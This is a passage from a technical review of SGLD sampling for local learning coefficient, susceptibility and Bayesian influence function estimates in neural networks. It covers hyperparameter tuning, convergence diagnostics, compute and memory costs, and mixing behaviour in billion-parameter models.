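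The documentation for the older interface, Timaeus' *devinterp package*, describes a tool for sweeping over settings. By default, it combines eight step sizes between 10⁻⁶ and 0.01 with eight inverse temperatures and plots the LLC averaged over the last 50 steps of each run. A good step size should lie in a range where the estimate barely changes with step size. The estimate need not be stable across temperatures, because each temperature has its own target distribution.

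Hitchcock and colleagues describe a full procedure, which they used with RMSProp-SGLD:

1. Choose several checkpoints from the training run, and sweep over step size, nβ and γ on a logarithmic scale.
2. Run several independent chains at each setting and inspect the loss traces. In a healthy trace, the loss rises above its value at the checkpoint and then fluctuates around a stable level.
3. Reject a setting if the traces have large spikes, do not level off or have significant autocorrelation, or if different chains level off at different values.
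4. Extend the sweep until one setting works at all the chosen checkpoints. If none does, use more steps or larger minibatches.
5. Run that setting at every checkpoint and inspect all the traces again.

The settings stay the same throughout because a change in nβ or γ halfway through training could be mistaken for a change in the network. The procedure for choosing them doesn't use the susceptibilities, which prevents settings from being chosen because they give an attractive result.

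A weakness of this approach is that it selects nβ and γ by whether the traces look healthy, so the sampler's limitations partly decide what the study measures. Hitchcock and colleagues acknowledge that the need for stable sampling substantially constrains the choice, and they did not study systematically how much their results depend on it. Instead, they point to a prediction they made from their susceptibilities, that the percolation model would learn faster from grids with fewer occupied sites. Retraining confirmed it, which is good evidence that the measurements were useful but doesn't show that the samples were accurate.

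The loss trace can also level off while the chain is still far from finished. In the percolation experiment, the constant a in RMSProp-SGLD was 0.001, which limited each weight's step size to 0.0001. At that limit, a flat direction needs at least 40,000 steps to relax, but the chains ran for only 10,240. This does not show in the loss trace, because moving along a flat direction does not change the loss.

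### Autocorrelation, effective sample size and R-hat

Successive draws from a chain resemble each other, so 200 draws contain less information than 200 independent samples. Let ρ_k be the correlation between loss readings that are k draws apart. The autocorrelation time is

τ = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + ...)

and the effective sample size (ESS) of N draws is N/τ.

Suppose four chains of 200 draws sample a bowl with 200 stiff directions, so that the LLC is 100, and ρ_k = 0.9^k. The autocorrelation time is 19, so the 800 draws give an effective sample size of about 42. The excess loss multiplied by nβ has a standard deviation of 10 in this bowl, so the standard error of the LLC is 10/√42, or about 1.5. Treating the draws as independent would give 0.35.

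An error of 1.5% is small, but the same chains would be much less useful for influence functions. With 42 independent samples, the estimated correlation between two examples' losses has a standard error of about 0.15, so weak correlations would be indistinguishable from noise.

R-hat compares the chains with each other. Let W be the average variance within a chain and V the variance of the chains' means. Then

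R̂ = √( (N - 1)/N + V/W )

If all the chains sample the same distribution and are long enough, R̂ is close to 1. Suppose the four chains have means of 96, 98, 103 and 107, and the average variance within chains, W, is 100. The variance of the chain means, V, is then 24.7, and R̂ is 1.11. Statisticians once commonly accepted values up to 1.1, but many now want less than 1.01. With an autocorrelation time of 19, getting below 1.01 takes about 950 draws per chain, so even a correct sampler would usually fail the stricter test with 200 draws per chain.

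A common variant, split R-hat, cuts each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, so it also detects a drift that all the chains share. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) applies split R-hat to the log posterior density instead of individual weights. Swapping two hidden units does not change the density, so R-hat does not rise when chains reach networks that differ only in the order of their units.

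### Chains that agree because they have not moved

R-hat works best when the chains start far apart, because agreement then suggests that they no longer depend on their starting points. Chains sampling around a checkpoint normally all start at w*, so they can agree simply because none of them has moved far from it.

In a bowl with 10,000 soft directions of curvature 0.001, with nβ = 10,000, γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the true LLC is 5,000, and exact samples would give an estimate of about 4,550. Each direction needs 182,000 steps to relax. Chains of 5,000 steps, with the last 500 retained, give an estimate of about 231, though the chains typically differ by only a few units.

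If the researcher computes every loss exactly, the trace rises from 220 to 243 over the retained steps, and split R̂ detects the rise. Suppose instead that each reading uses a fresh minibatch of 256 examples, and the loss has a standard deviation of 1 across examples. After multiplication by nβ, the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 625, which hides the rise. The readings look independent, so the ESS is close to 500 per chain and R̂ is 1.00. These diagnostics look excellent, although the estimate is about 20 times too low.

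Measuring the loss on the same examples at every draw removes most of this noise. Doubling the chain length and checking whether the estimate changes also helps. A stricter test would start some chains too far from the checkpoint, for example by first running them with a tenth of the intended nβ and ten times the step size. After the switch to the intended settings, the loss should fall in these chains and rise in those that started at the checkpoint, until the two groups have the same loss.

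### Temperature checks

A chain's effective temperature can be measured while it runs. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel et al., 2020) describes two ways to do this. One, the kinetic temperature, compares the average squared velocity with its intended value. Its sampling distribution is known, so researchers can calculate how large a deviation chance would explain. However, it requires a sampler with momentum, and velocities settle long before positions do, so a short SGHMC chain can have the right kinetic temperature while its weights are still close to the checkpoint.

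The configurational temperature uses positions and gradients, so it also works for SGLD. For a tethered posterior, with distances measured from the checkpoint, it is

T = (1/d) × average of (w - w*) · [ nβ ∇L_n(w) + γ(w - w*) ]

where d is the number of weights being sampled. Integration by parts shows that exact samples give T = 1 on average. This holds for any shape of loss for which the averages exist, and the checkpoint does not have to be a minimum. The minibatch gradient that the sampler computes at each step can stand in for the full one, because its error is independent of the current position. The check therefore adds almost no computation.

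In a bowl, T is the chain's variance divided by the correct variance, averaged over directions, so a correct chain gives T = 1. T would reveal the problem with the 10,000 soft directions above, where it would be about 0.05. It would also reveal the problem in the earlier example, where the effects of minibatch noise and the tether cancelled in the LLC estimate but T would be about 1.26.

Because T is an average, directions that are too hot can still cancel out directions that are too cold. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) reduces this risk by computing the kinetic and configurational temperatures separately for each weight matrix and bias vector. The kinetic estimates generally agreed with the intended temperature. The configurational estimates were noisier and occasionally fell below zero, although a true temperature cannot be negative.

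Spider's *Sampler Health Checks*, a page of software documentation, suggests keeping the ratio of effective to intended temperature between about 0.8 and 1.2, and the ratio of gradient noise to injected noise between 0.1 and 1. It describes both ranges as heuristics. If the noise ratio refers to variances, it is the δ from earlier sections, and a value of 1 would double the temperature, so the top of the noise range would conflict with the temperature range.

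These sources all cover ordinary Bayesian neural networks or general-purpose samplers. Temperature checks look well suited to a tethered posterior, but nobody appears to have published any for one. The closest equivalent is the acceptance probability that Lau and colleagues compute. It measures the error of individual steps and would not reveal a chain that is too short.

### Signs of failure

Some failures are visible in the estimate or the trace without any further calculation.

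| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative LLC estimate | The checkpoint is on a slope, or an unlucky minibatch made its loss look too high | Recompute the checkpoint's loss on the full dataset. If the estimate stays negative, it is not an LLC |
| Estimate above d/2 | Steps too large, too much minibatch noise, or samples far outside the local region | Reduce the step size or enlarge the minibatch, and check how far the weights moved |
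| Missing values (NaN) | The chain diverged, often because the step size exceeds the stability limit | Reduce the step size |
| Large spikes in the trace | The chain is close to instability or has entered a steep region | Reduce the step size |
| Trace still rising at the end | The chain has not had time to spread out, so the estimate is too low | Run longer |
| Trace stays at the checkpoint's loss | Steps too small | Increase the step size |
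| Chains level off at different values | The chains are in different regions or mix very slowly | Run longer. If they remain apart, a stiffer tether may help but changes the target |

In a quadratic bowl, exact samples never give an average above d/2, so a clear excess is strong evidence of a problem. A value below d/2 is only weak evidence that the chain worked, because an estimate for the ten-layer linear network described earlier could be 11 times too high without exceeding d/2. When only one attention head varies, d is the number of weights in that head.

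RMSProp-SGLD tends to produce missing values, which are hard to overlook. But chains with no visible failure can also be wrong, as the superconductivity example showed.

### How much the settings matter for influence functions

Kreer and colleagues tested an image classifier with two million weights, combining four values of nβ from 100 to 3,000 with five values of γ from 1,000 to 100,000, and using burn-in periods of 0 and 100 steps. They retrained the network on random subsets of its data and measured the correlation between the losses predicted by the BIF and the actual losses. With 100 burn-in steps, the correlation was stable as long as the loss trace converged.

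This is reassuring, since γ/(nβ) varied by a factor of 3,000 across the sweep. When the tether is much stiffer than the loss, the BIF is approximately the dot product of two examples' gradients, divided by -γ. Changing γ then rescales every score without changing the ranking, which may explain part of the stability. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the BIF consistently predicted retraining better than GradSim, a baseline that uses only these dot products.

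The results were worse for a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on 100 random halves of a Wikipedia dataset and repeated the comparison. The BIF scored 0.110, compared with 0.198 for GradSim and 0.221 for EK-FAC, a method that approximates the inverse Hessian. The BIF's score was the best from a wide search over settings, and its scores varied considerably across them. Most users could not run such a search, because scoring the settings requires many retrained models.

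Kreer and colleagues concede that nobody yet understands well how nβ, γ and the step size interact in language models. They blame immature sampling practice and expect better samplers to help resolve this. The comparison with GradSim gives their view some support, because a well-sampled BIF with a stiff enough tether should rank examples much as GradSim does. The match would not be exact, since the BIF runs varied only the attention weights and used correlations instead of covariances.

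The chains were also short. With plain SGLD at the published settings, a chain keeps 95% of its displacement along a flat direction from one step to the next. At that rate, four chains of 300 draws would estimate the correlation between two unrelated examples with a standard error of about 0.13.

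## What one checkpoint costs in forward passes, backward passes and memory

Longer chains would fix many of these problems, so the available compute often limits how good the samples are. The simplest way to compare compute is to count passes through the network. A forward pass computes the loss on one example, and a backward pass then computes the gradient. At each layer, the forward pass multiplies the layer's input by a weight matrix. The backward pass does two multiplications of the same size, one to get the gradient with respect to the weights and one to pass the gradient back to the layer below. A backward pass therefore takes about as much compute as two forward passes, and computing the gradient on one example takes about as much as three forward passes in total.

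SGLD, RMSProp-SGLD, AdamSGLD and SGHMC all take one forward and one backward pass per minibatch example at each step. Counting a backward pass as two forward passes, a step with m examples takes the compute of 3m forward passes. Drawing the noise and updating the running averages adds only a few operations per weight, which is negligible for a large network. One of these samplers can therefore use fewer resources than another only by taking fewer steps or using less memory. The exception is control variates, which raise the compute per step to 6m forward passes.

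### Memory

Hitchcock and Hoogland's pseudocode shows what each sampler has to store between steps. This is mostly buffers, which are arrays with one number per weight. The table gives the buffers' total size for a model with 9 billion weights.

| Sampler | Buffers | Number | 16-bit numbers | 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Weights, copy of the checkpoint, gradient | 3 | 54 GB | 108 GB |
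| RMSProp-SGLD | The same, plus average squared gradient | 4 | 72 GB | 144 GB |
| SGHMC | The same as SGLD, plus velocity | 4 | 72 GB | 144 GB |
| AdamSGLD | The same as SGLD, plus average gradient and average squared gradient | 5 | 90 GB | 180 GB |

The sampler keeps a copy of the checkpoint because the tether pulls towards it at every step. Training with Adam also takes four buffers (weights, gradient and two averages), so hardware that can train a model with Adam can usually run RMSProp-SGLD on it at the same precision. The backward pass also needs the intermediate outputs of every layer, whose size depends on the minibatch and the length of the texts, not on the sampler.

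Using 16-bit numbers halves the memory but can stop some weights from moving. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008. With a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁸, which Lau and colleagues used for their largest networks, the noise moves a weight by only about 0.00014 per step. A weight of 1 would round back to its old value at every step and never leave the checkpoint. A weight of 0.01 would move normally, because bfloat16 numbers near 0.01 are only about 0.00006 apart. Kreer and colleagues used bfloat16 for their speed tests, but their step size of 5 × 10⁻⁶ made the noise about 16 times larger, so this problem was much milder.

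### LLC estimates reuse the gradient steps

For an LLC estimate, the sampler already computes a minibatch loss at every step to get the gradient, and Hitchcock and Hoogland average these losses after burn-in. Nearly all of the compute therefore goes to the gradient steps.

Their benchmark chains took 50,000 steps with minibatches of 500. That makes 25 million per-example gradients, which take as much compute as 75 million forward passes, or 25 epochs of training on their million examples. Computing the checkpoint's own loss on the full dataset would add a million forward passes, or 1.3%. This is probably the best use of extra computation in an LLC run, because an error in that loss can shift the whole estimate.

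Training the small language model they also studied took about an hour on one TPUv4, a Google chip for machine learning. Tracking the LLC of one attention head over training took about 15 minutes on the same type of chip. The eight curves for a single head, one for each combination of sampler and step size, therefore took about twice as long as training the model. Curves for all 32 heads with one sampler and step size would take about eight hours.

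### Susceptibilities and influence functions need separate evaluations

The losses from gradient steps are of little use for estimating a covariance. Estimating how the losses on two examples vary together requires both losses at the same weights, for many settings of the weights. A minibatch contains so few examples that two particular ones will almost never appear together. The researcher therefore has to run forward passes over all the examples of interest at every draw. Kreer and colleagues run these passes separately from the ones that move the chain.

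The 9-billion-parameter reward model of Wang and colleagues shows how much this adds. They built it from Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, and each training example is a pair of answers to the same prompt. They computed the susceptibilities of benchmark losses with these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Sampler | RMSProp-SGLD, decay rate 0.99, constant a = 0.1 |
| Base step size | 10⁻⁷ |
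| nβ | 300 |
| γ | 50,000 |
| Chains | 4 |
| Draws per chain | 100, with 30 steps between draws |
| Minibatch | 16 pairs |
| Training pairs to score | 74,508 |
| Benchmark prompts to score | 1,327 |

The four chains took 12,000 gradient steps in total and processed 192,000 pairs. Suppose that they scored every training pair and every benchmark prompt at each of the 400 draws, as the method implies. If one unit is a forward pass on one pair, the costs are:

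| Part of the work | Calculation | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | 192,000 × 3 | 576,000 |
| Evaluations | 400 × 75,835 | 30,334,000 |
| Total | | 30,910,000 |
| For comparison, one epoch of training | 74,508 × 3 | 223,524 |

The whole run takes the same compute as 138 epochs of training, although the reward model trained for only one. Evaluations account for 98% of that compute, and the gradient steps alone would take the same compute as 2.6 epochs.

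This count is too low because it treats each benchmark prompt as a single pair. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, both written in three styles, so there are six answers to score. Counting answers instead of pairs gives about 63 million forward passes for the evaluations, and their share is still 98%. The count also assumes that all the texts have similar lengths.

Wang and colleagues report that this run took about 2,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia B200 chips. That is roughly nine answers per second on each GPU. If time is proportional to the number of passes, the gradient steps took about 37 of those GPU-hours, and one epoch of training would take about 14.

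The same computation would have been enough to retrain the model about 138 times. That many runs could test the effects of a few dozen deliberate changes to the data, but not the effect of removing each of 74,508 pairs one at a time. Sampling is therefore a reasonable choice when a researcher wants a score for every training example, but it is harder to justify when the aim is only to remove a known bias. The paper acknowledges that the closest competing method, SteerRM, needs no training. SteerRM suppresses features related to formatting while the model runs, and its best gain on the hard test items was 13.2 percentage points, compared with the paper's 14.2.

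Once the losses are saved to disk, further analyses take almost no compute. The main experiment used three benchmark losses, and a second one split the same benchmark into fifteen. Regrouping the recorded losses would give those fifteen without new forward passes. Each new reweighting of the data requires retraining, but by this count that adds less than 1% to the compute used for sampling.

### Storing the losses

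Storing one loss per example takes little space. The Gemma run produced about 30 million losses, or 121 megabytes. But language models have a separate loss for every token, the word or piece of a word that they predict. In the fine-tuning test on Pythia-14M, Kreer and colleagues had 1,200 draws and 4,352 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Storing every loss as a 32-bit number takes about 21 gigabytes, compared with 56 megabytes for the model's weights.

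Averaging the token losses over each text first reduces the data to 21 megabytes. In tests, the averaged version predicted the results of retraining as accurately as the per-token version and was orders of magnitude faster. The individual token losses are needed only to find which words influence each other.

Keeping the sampled weights is rarely practical. At 16-bit precision, the 400 draws from the Gemma run would fill about 7 terabytes. Without the saved weights, there is nothing to evaluate a test question on if it is added after the run. Saving the random seeds partly solves this, because the program can then repeat the gradient steps and evaluate only the new question. For the Gemma run, repeating the steps would take about 2% of the original computation. However, the steps must be repeated exactly, and GPU calculations often differ slightly between runs.

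### The BIF compared with EK-FAC

EK-FAC, the main alternative to the BIF, first fits an approximation to the Hessian, which takes a lot of compute but happens only once. It then computes a gradient for each example and combines the gradients in pairs. The BIF needs no fit, but it requires one forward pass per draw for every example, whether a training example or a query (an example whose loss the researcher wants to explain).

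Kreer and colleagues timed both methods in two settings and got opposite results.

| | Pythia language models | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | Up to 2.8 billion weights | 2 million weights |
| Training examples to score | 400 texts | Up to 47,500 images |
| Queries | 18 | 10,000 |
| Draws for the BIF | 2,000 | 400 |
| Faster method | BIF, by a factor of about 100 for the largest models | EK-FAC, by a factor of about 5 |

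EK-FAC needs its whole fit even for the 18 queries in the Pythia test. The fit used a million texts, so it took computation equivalent to at least 3 million forward passes. The BIF took the equivalent of about 1 million, with 836,000 for evaluations and 192,000 for gradient steps. Each further query adds 2,000 forward passes to the BIF and very little computation to EK-FAC, so by this count the two methods would need the same amount of computation at about 1,000 queries.

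By the same count, the BIF has only a threefold advantage, so most of the hundredfold difference must have another cause. One possible cause is the matrix decompositions in the fit, whose compute grows with the cube of a layer's width. Another is that EK-FAC ran out of memory on the four GPUs in its normal mode, so Kreer and colleagues had to use its most extreme memory-saving mode, which moves part of the work to the much slower CPU. With more memory or a fit on fewer texts, the BIF's advantage would probably be much smaller.

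In the image test, the fit took little time because the model was so small, and it served all 10,000 queries. The BIF had to evaluate every query and every training image 400 times.

The timings also leave out tuning. EK-FAC worked well with its default settings, while the BIF usually needs a search over step size, nβ and γ, and Kreer and colleagues concede that this search can take up most of the total time. They also did not measure accuracy on the large Pythia models, because retraining those would have taken too much compute. The result therefore shows that the BIF is faster on those models, but not whether it is as accurate as EK-FAC.

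The BIF has a clearer advantage for comparing individual tokens. One forward pass gives the loss on every token in a text, so the same draws show how each training token relates to each query token. EK-FAC would need a separate scoring pass for every query token. In the Pythia test, where texts had up to 150 tokens, that could mean as many as 2,700 passes for 18 queries.

Other methods replace computation with storage. TrackStar, which Kreer and colleagues describe but did not test, stores a compressed gradient for every training example. It can search the full training data of a language model with 8 billion weights, but the stored gradients take up to 87 terabytes.

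### Sampling one component at a time

To study a single part of a network, such as an attention head, researchers freeze all the other weights at their checkpoint values. The gradient, the noise and the pull toward the checkpoint then act only on that part's weights. This method, called weight-restricted sampling, measures how the loss responds when only that part varies.

Timaeus's *DevInterp* library requires a separate sampling run for each component in a susceptibility calculation, because when all the weights move together, there is no way to tell how much of a change in the loss came from one head. A single run is enough for both an LLC and a BIF if they concern the same set of weights.

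The LLCs of separate components do not add up to the LLC of the whole network, so a sweep over all the heads can't replace a run on the full network. For the loss x²y² at x = y = 0, for example, varying either variable alone leaves the loss at zero, so both restricted LLCs are 0, but the full LLC is ½.

Restricting sampling to a subset of the weights saves a lot of memory. An attention head in Pythia-1.4B has about a million weights, so the checkpoint copy, the gradient and any running averages take a few megabytes each instead of several gigabytes. Several chains can also share one copy of the frozen weights.

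Restricting sampling to one head saves less computation, because the forward pass still has to go through the whole network. The backward pass can stop at the head's layer and skip the weight gradients of every other component. Computing a gradient then takes as much work as between one and two forward passes, depending on how deep the head is, instead of three. This helps with LLC estimates but makes little difference when evaluations make up 98% of the work.

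Evaluations can also take less compute, because the layers below the head never change. A program could store their output for the evaluation texts once and recompute only the layers from the head upwards. Averaged over all the heads, this would roughly halve the compute needed for evaluation. For a model as wide as Pythia-1.4B, the stored output takes about 4 kilobytes per token, or 4 gigabytes for a million tokens.

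Even so, a separate run for each head adds up to many gradient steps. Gordon and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the attention heads of six Pythia models, with four chains of 100 draws each. They took 55 steps between draws for the smallest model and 160 for Pythia-1.4B. Each head of Pythia-1.4B therefore took 64,000 steps. The model has 24 layers of 16 heads, so one checkpoint needs 384 runs and almost 25 million gradient steps.

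They did not log the exact computing time, but each model took at most five days. Pythia-1.4B ran on ten machines with four H200 GPUs each, so it took at most 4,800 GPU-hours, or 12.5 per head. At that rate, following all the heads through 20 checkpoints would take 7,680 runs and up to 96,000 GPU-hours. Although the Gemma model is more than six times as large, its run took only 2,000 hours because it measured benchmark losses rather than components, so one set of chains was enough.

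### Ways to reduce the cost

When evaluating draws takes most of the compute, the best way to save compute is to take fewer draws and space them further apart. In the Gemma run, evaluating one draw took as much compute as 1,580 gradient steps, but the chains took only 30 steps between draws.

Suppose the correlation between losses falls by a factor of e every 300 steps. The 400 draws would then have an effective sample size of about 20. Taking 26 draws, each 600 steps apart, would give the same effective sample size for about 2.7 million units instead of 30.9 million. The size of this reduction depends on how slowly the losses decorrelate. If they decorrelated within a few steps, the 400 draws would have an effective sample size of nearly 400, and wider spacing would not help.

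Burn-in also takes little compute in this situation. Discarding the first 3,000 steps of a chain would take about as much compute as evaluating two draws, so saving compute is no reason to skip it. For LLC estimates, however, burn-in takes a lot of compute, because a discarded step requires as much as any other. Burn-in took nine-tenths of the computation in Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark.

Shrinking the evaluation set reduces the compute almost in proportion. Scoring a random tenth of the training pairs would have reduced the Gemma run to about 4.1 million units. A tenth is enough to compare broad categories of data, but Wang and colleagues needed a score for every pair to reweight the dataset. Timaeus's library has an option to limit the number of evaluation batches per draw. With language models, taking many tokens from each text also reduces the number of forward passes. The 780,000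 tokens that Gordon and colleagues studied would take 780,000 forward passes per draw if each came from a different text, but only 780 if each text supplied a thousand.

Shortening the texts also saves computation, but it can damage the data. In the Gemma run, truncation cut off 2,504 pairs before the end of the prompt, so the two texts in each pair became identical. The model gives both the same score, so the loss is log 2 whatever the weights are. These pairs all had exactly the same susceptibilities, and Wang and colleagues removed them.

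Running four chains in parallel on four machines takes about a quarter as long as running them one after another, but the total computation is the same. Each chain needs its own burn-in and its own copy of any weights that vary. Splitting the same number of steps among too many chains leaves each one too short to get past burn-in.

Tuning can take more computation than the measurement. A search over 64 settings, the default number in the older *DevInterp* tool, takes 64 times as much computation as a single LLC estimate if every trial is a full-length run. Reusing the chosen settings for 100 checkpoints reduces the overhead to 64%. Tuning adds proportionally less for susceptibilities, because the loss traces come from the gradient steps and need no extra evaluations. Sixty-four full-length trials on Gemma would take about 1.2 times as much computation as measuring one checkpoint, or 6% of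 the computation for measuring 20.

Results from one model can sometimes replace sampling on another. Wang and colleagues used data weights computed with Gemma 2 9B to train models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. Accuracy on the hard test items rose by 16.0 and 13.6 percentage points, about as much as in the original model. Sampling the larger model directly would probably have taken around 6,000 GPU-hours. The gain was only 2.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B, which belongs to a different model family, so the weights may transfer well only between closely related models.

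## Mixing in models with billions of parameters

A chain has mixed when its position no longer depends on where it started and its samples cover the whole tethered posterior. The faster a chain mixes, the fewer steps a run needs. Sampling the global posterior is harder because chains must also travel between distant minima. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that most research on sampling neural networks has focused on this harder problem and that sampling around a single minimum has received little attention.

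A chain around one checkpoint doesn't need to reach other minima, and usually it couldn't. Suppose the loss is 0.01 higher on the ridge between two minima. At nβ = 72,000, the density on the ridge is lower by a factor of about 10³¹⁴. At nβ = 300, which Wang and colleagues used for their 9-billion-parameter reward model, the factor is only 20, so the loss alone would let the chain cross. The tether prevents this, because with γ = 50,000, moving a distance of 1 from the checkpoint towards another minimum lowers the density by a factor of e^(25,000).

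### What the number of weights does by itself

When the loss is quadratic, the chain relaxes along each direction independently. It therefore takes the same number of steps to relax along nine billion directions of equal curvature as along one.

Model size has a small effect on mixing time when the whole distribution has to be right, not just an average. After t steps, a chain that starts at the checkpoint falls short of the target variance in each direction by a fraction e^(-εkt), and each shortfall adds to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target. The time needed to bring the divergence below 0.01 grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights, from 0.8 relaxation times with one direction to 6.5 with nine billion.

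The spread of curvatures matters far more. The steepest direction, with stiffness k_max = nβh_max + γ, keeps the step size below 4/k_max. Only the tether acts on a flat direction, so it relaxes in about 2/(εγ) steps. Putting the two together gives

relaxation time of a flat direction > k_max / (2γ)

A larger model is therefore slower to sample if its steepest direction is steeper, and adding depth can make it steeper. In a deep linear network with the benchmark's squared-error loss, the curvature is typically about 2 when one nonzero diagonal entry of a single layer changes. It is about 20 when the matching entry changes in all ten layers of a ten-layer network, because the ten changes add up in the output. With 40 layers, the deepest in the benchmark, the curvature is about 80.

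### Small errors in many weights

Errors that are negligible in each direction can also add up in a large model. If a bowl has 10 million equally stiff directions, gradients are exact and εk = 0.1, the variance in each direction is 2.5% too large. The LLC estimate is then also 2.5% too high, the same relative error as with ten directions.

The squared distance of a draw from the checkpoint is a sum over 10 million directions, so it normally varies by only about 0.04%, and an excess of 2.5% is obvious from a single draw. The Wasserstein distance between the sampled distribution as a whole and the target grows with the square root of the number of directions, d, so the step size must shrink like 1/√d to keep that distance fixed.

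The traditional accept-or-reject test is sensitive to the same accumulation. In this bowl, the logarithm of the acceptance ratio averages -d(εk)³/32, which is about -310, and the test would accept roughly one step in 10³⁵. A step about eight times smaller would raise the acceptance rate to a little over half. Roberts and Rosenthal derived the general rule in 1998, showing that the step size of a Langevin sampler with the test has to shrink like d^(-1/3).

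Theory predicts that Langevin methods slow down as the dimension d grows, but the slowdown comes from requiring accuracy in all directions jointly. LLCs and covariances of losses need accurate variances, whose relative error in a bowl-shaped loss does not grow with d. For the same reason, the acceptance probability that Lau and colleagues use to judge their step size becomes a very strict standard in a large network, so an LLC estimate can be good even when the acceptance probability is low.

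The absolute error does grow. A 2.5% excess on an LLC of 5 million is 125,000, which could hide a real difference between two checkpoints unless both estimates have nearly the same error.

### Why the benchmark can succeed without full mixing

The deep linear benchmark uses nβ ≈ 72,000 and γ = 1. If the largest curvature is 1, plain SGLD is stable only for step sizes below 5.5 × 10⁻⁵, so flat directions take at least 36,000 steps to relax, in a run of 50,000 steps.

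Even this estimate is optimistic, because at the stability limit the sampled variance in the steepest direction is too large to be useful. Limiting the excess variance in that direction to 10% requires a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁶, which raises the relaxation time to about 400,000 steps. With a largest curvature of 20, as in the ten-layer example, the relaxation time would be more than 700,000 steps even at the stability limit.

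The LLC estimate can still be accurate, because movement along an exactly flat direction doesn't change the loss, so only the directions that affect the loss need to converge. At a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁶, every direction with curvature above about 0.0002 comes within 5% of its target variance during the 45,000 burn-in steps.

That reasoning covers the directions with nonzero curvature. The rest of the LLC comes from directions that are flat to second order but where the loss rises when several layers change together. For example, the ten-layer network of width 1,000 and target rank 500 has an LLC of 443,750. Curved directions contribute 375,000 of this, and the other 68,750 comes from ten 500-by-500 blocks, one per layer, whose product should stay at zero.

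If every entry of these blocks has moved independently by a typical amount s, the loss from their product is about 500¹¹ × s²⁰. This loss times nβ reaches 68,750 when s is about 0.033. At a step size of 10⁻⁶, a random walk covers that distance in roughly 1,100 steps, whereas full relaxation along an exactly flat direction would take two million. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that the benchmark works better in wide networks because each entry of the product sums so many terms that even small changes raise the loss.

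For the loss x²y², this method works if the checkpoint is at (1, 0). The loss confines y there, and y contributes about ½ to the estimate even if the chain hardly moves along x. The method fails if the checkpoint is at the origin, where the two lines of minima cross, because nothing confines y until x has moved away from zero. With the settings that Lau and colleagues used for their largest networks, a chain started at the origin reaches a variance of only 0.001 in each coordinate after 50,000 steps. The estimate at the end of the run is about 0.07, while exact samples would give 0.43 and the true LLC is ½.

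A flat direction along which the chain has not equilibrated is therefore harmless only if, as the chain moves along it, the loss still rises about as steeply in the other directions. The loss trace doesn't show whether this holds.

### Mixing in the Gemma 2 9B run

Wang and colleagues sampled their reward model with RMSProp-SGLD at a base step size of 10⁻⁷, nβ = 300, γ = 50,000 and a = 0.1. The values below are calculated from these settings, not measured.

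With a = 0.1, nearly all weights in a network this large take steps of the same size. Even if the full gradient had a norm of 100, at most a million weights (about 0.01%) could have gradients above 0.1. The sampler therefore behaves like plain SGLD with a step size of 10⁻⁶.

The step size rises slowly to its final value because the running average of squared gradients starts at 1. In a chain of 3,000 steps, it reaches half of that value after about 460 steps and 90% after about 900.

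Once the step size has settled, flat directions relax in only about 40 steps because the tether is so stiff. If the largest curvature were 1,000, the stiffest direction would be only seven times as stiff as a flat one. With γ = 1 instead, it would be 300,000 times as stiff, and flat directions would need at least 150,000 steps.

The stiff tether also determines what the chain samples, because it outweighs the loss in every direction where the curvature is below γ/(nβ), about 167. If most directions fall below that value, the target is close to an isotropic Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.0045 per weight, and a chain that mixes well does little more than draw random noise of that size.

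The published list of sampler settings includes no burn-in. After 30 steps, when the chain records its first draw, the variance in a flat direction is about 5% of its final value. It reaches roughly 70% after 200 steps and 90% after 300. Averaged over the chain's 100 draws, the variance is only about 5% below its final value.

The start-up could do more damage by adding a positive covariance between unrelated examples, because most losses rise together as the weights spread out. The 2,504 pairs that truncation had made identical provide a partial check. Their loss is constant, so their susceptibilities equal the covariances between the benchmark losses and the average training loss. Wang and colleagues report values of 0.00048 for the easy items, -0.00192 for the normal ones and 0.00047 for the hard ones. A large shared rise would have made all three positive, so it probably did not dominate.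 Minibatch noise in the training loss also affects these values, which limits what we can conclude from them.

### What the covariances measure under a stiff tether

Kreer and colleagues expand the covariance between two losses around the checkpoint. Applied to a nearly round Gaussian with variance 1/γ, their expansion gives

Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j) ≈ (g_i · g_j)/γ + tr(H_i H_j)/(2γ²)

where g_i is the gradient of the loss on example i at the checkpoint and H_i is its Hessian. The trace multiplies matching entries of the two Hessians and adds up the results.

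The leading term is a gradient dot product, which GradSim uses and which can be computed without sampling. The curvature term has an extra factor of γ in the denominator, but it sums contributions from many directions, so it need not be small. If two examples share a gradient of length 10 and their losses share one direction of curvature 1,000, the curvature term is a tenth of the gradient term. With a hundred such directions, it is ten times the gradient term.

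For a reward model, part of the curvature term has a simple form. The loss on a pair depends on the reward gap, the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other one. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the preferred answer, and let C be the covariance of two pairs' reward gaps over the samples. The ratio of the curvature term to the gradient term is then

p_i p_j C / 2

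if the reward is roughly linear in the weights. For a pair compared with itself at p = 0.9, the terms are equal when sampling moves its reward gap by about 1.6. For two weakly related pairs, C is much smaller and the gradient term dominates.

The reward may be far from linear over this distance. Most matrices in Gemma 2 9B take 3,584 inputs. If the inputs have a typical size of 1, a random change of 0.0045 in every weight changes each output by about 0.27. With weights of typical size 0.017, the output itself is about 1, so every such matrix would add noise roughly a quarter as large as its signal. Small changes to each weight can therefore add up to a large change in the network, and a second-order expansion may not be enough.

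Comparing the sampling-based scores with gradient dot products would show how much of the result is gradient similarity. Computing the dot product of every training pair's gradient with the three benchmark gradients would take about as much compute as one epoch of training, less than 1% of the sampling run's. If the dot products gave nearly the same scores, there would be little reason to sample at these settings. Wang and colleagues compared their weights with a reweighting based only on answer length, but their main comparisons include no gradient baseline.

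### Retraining tests on small models

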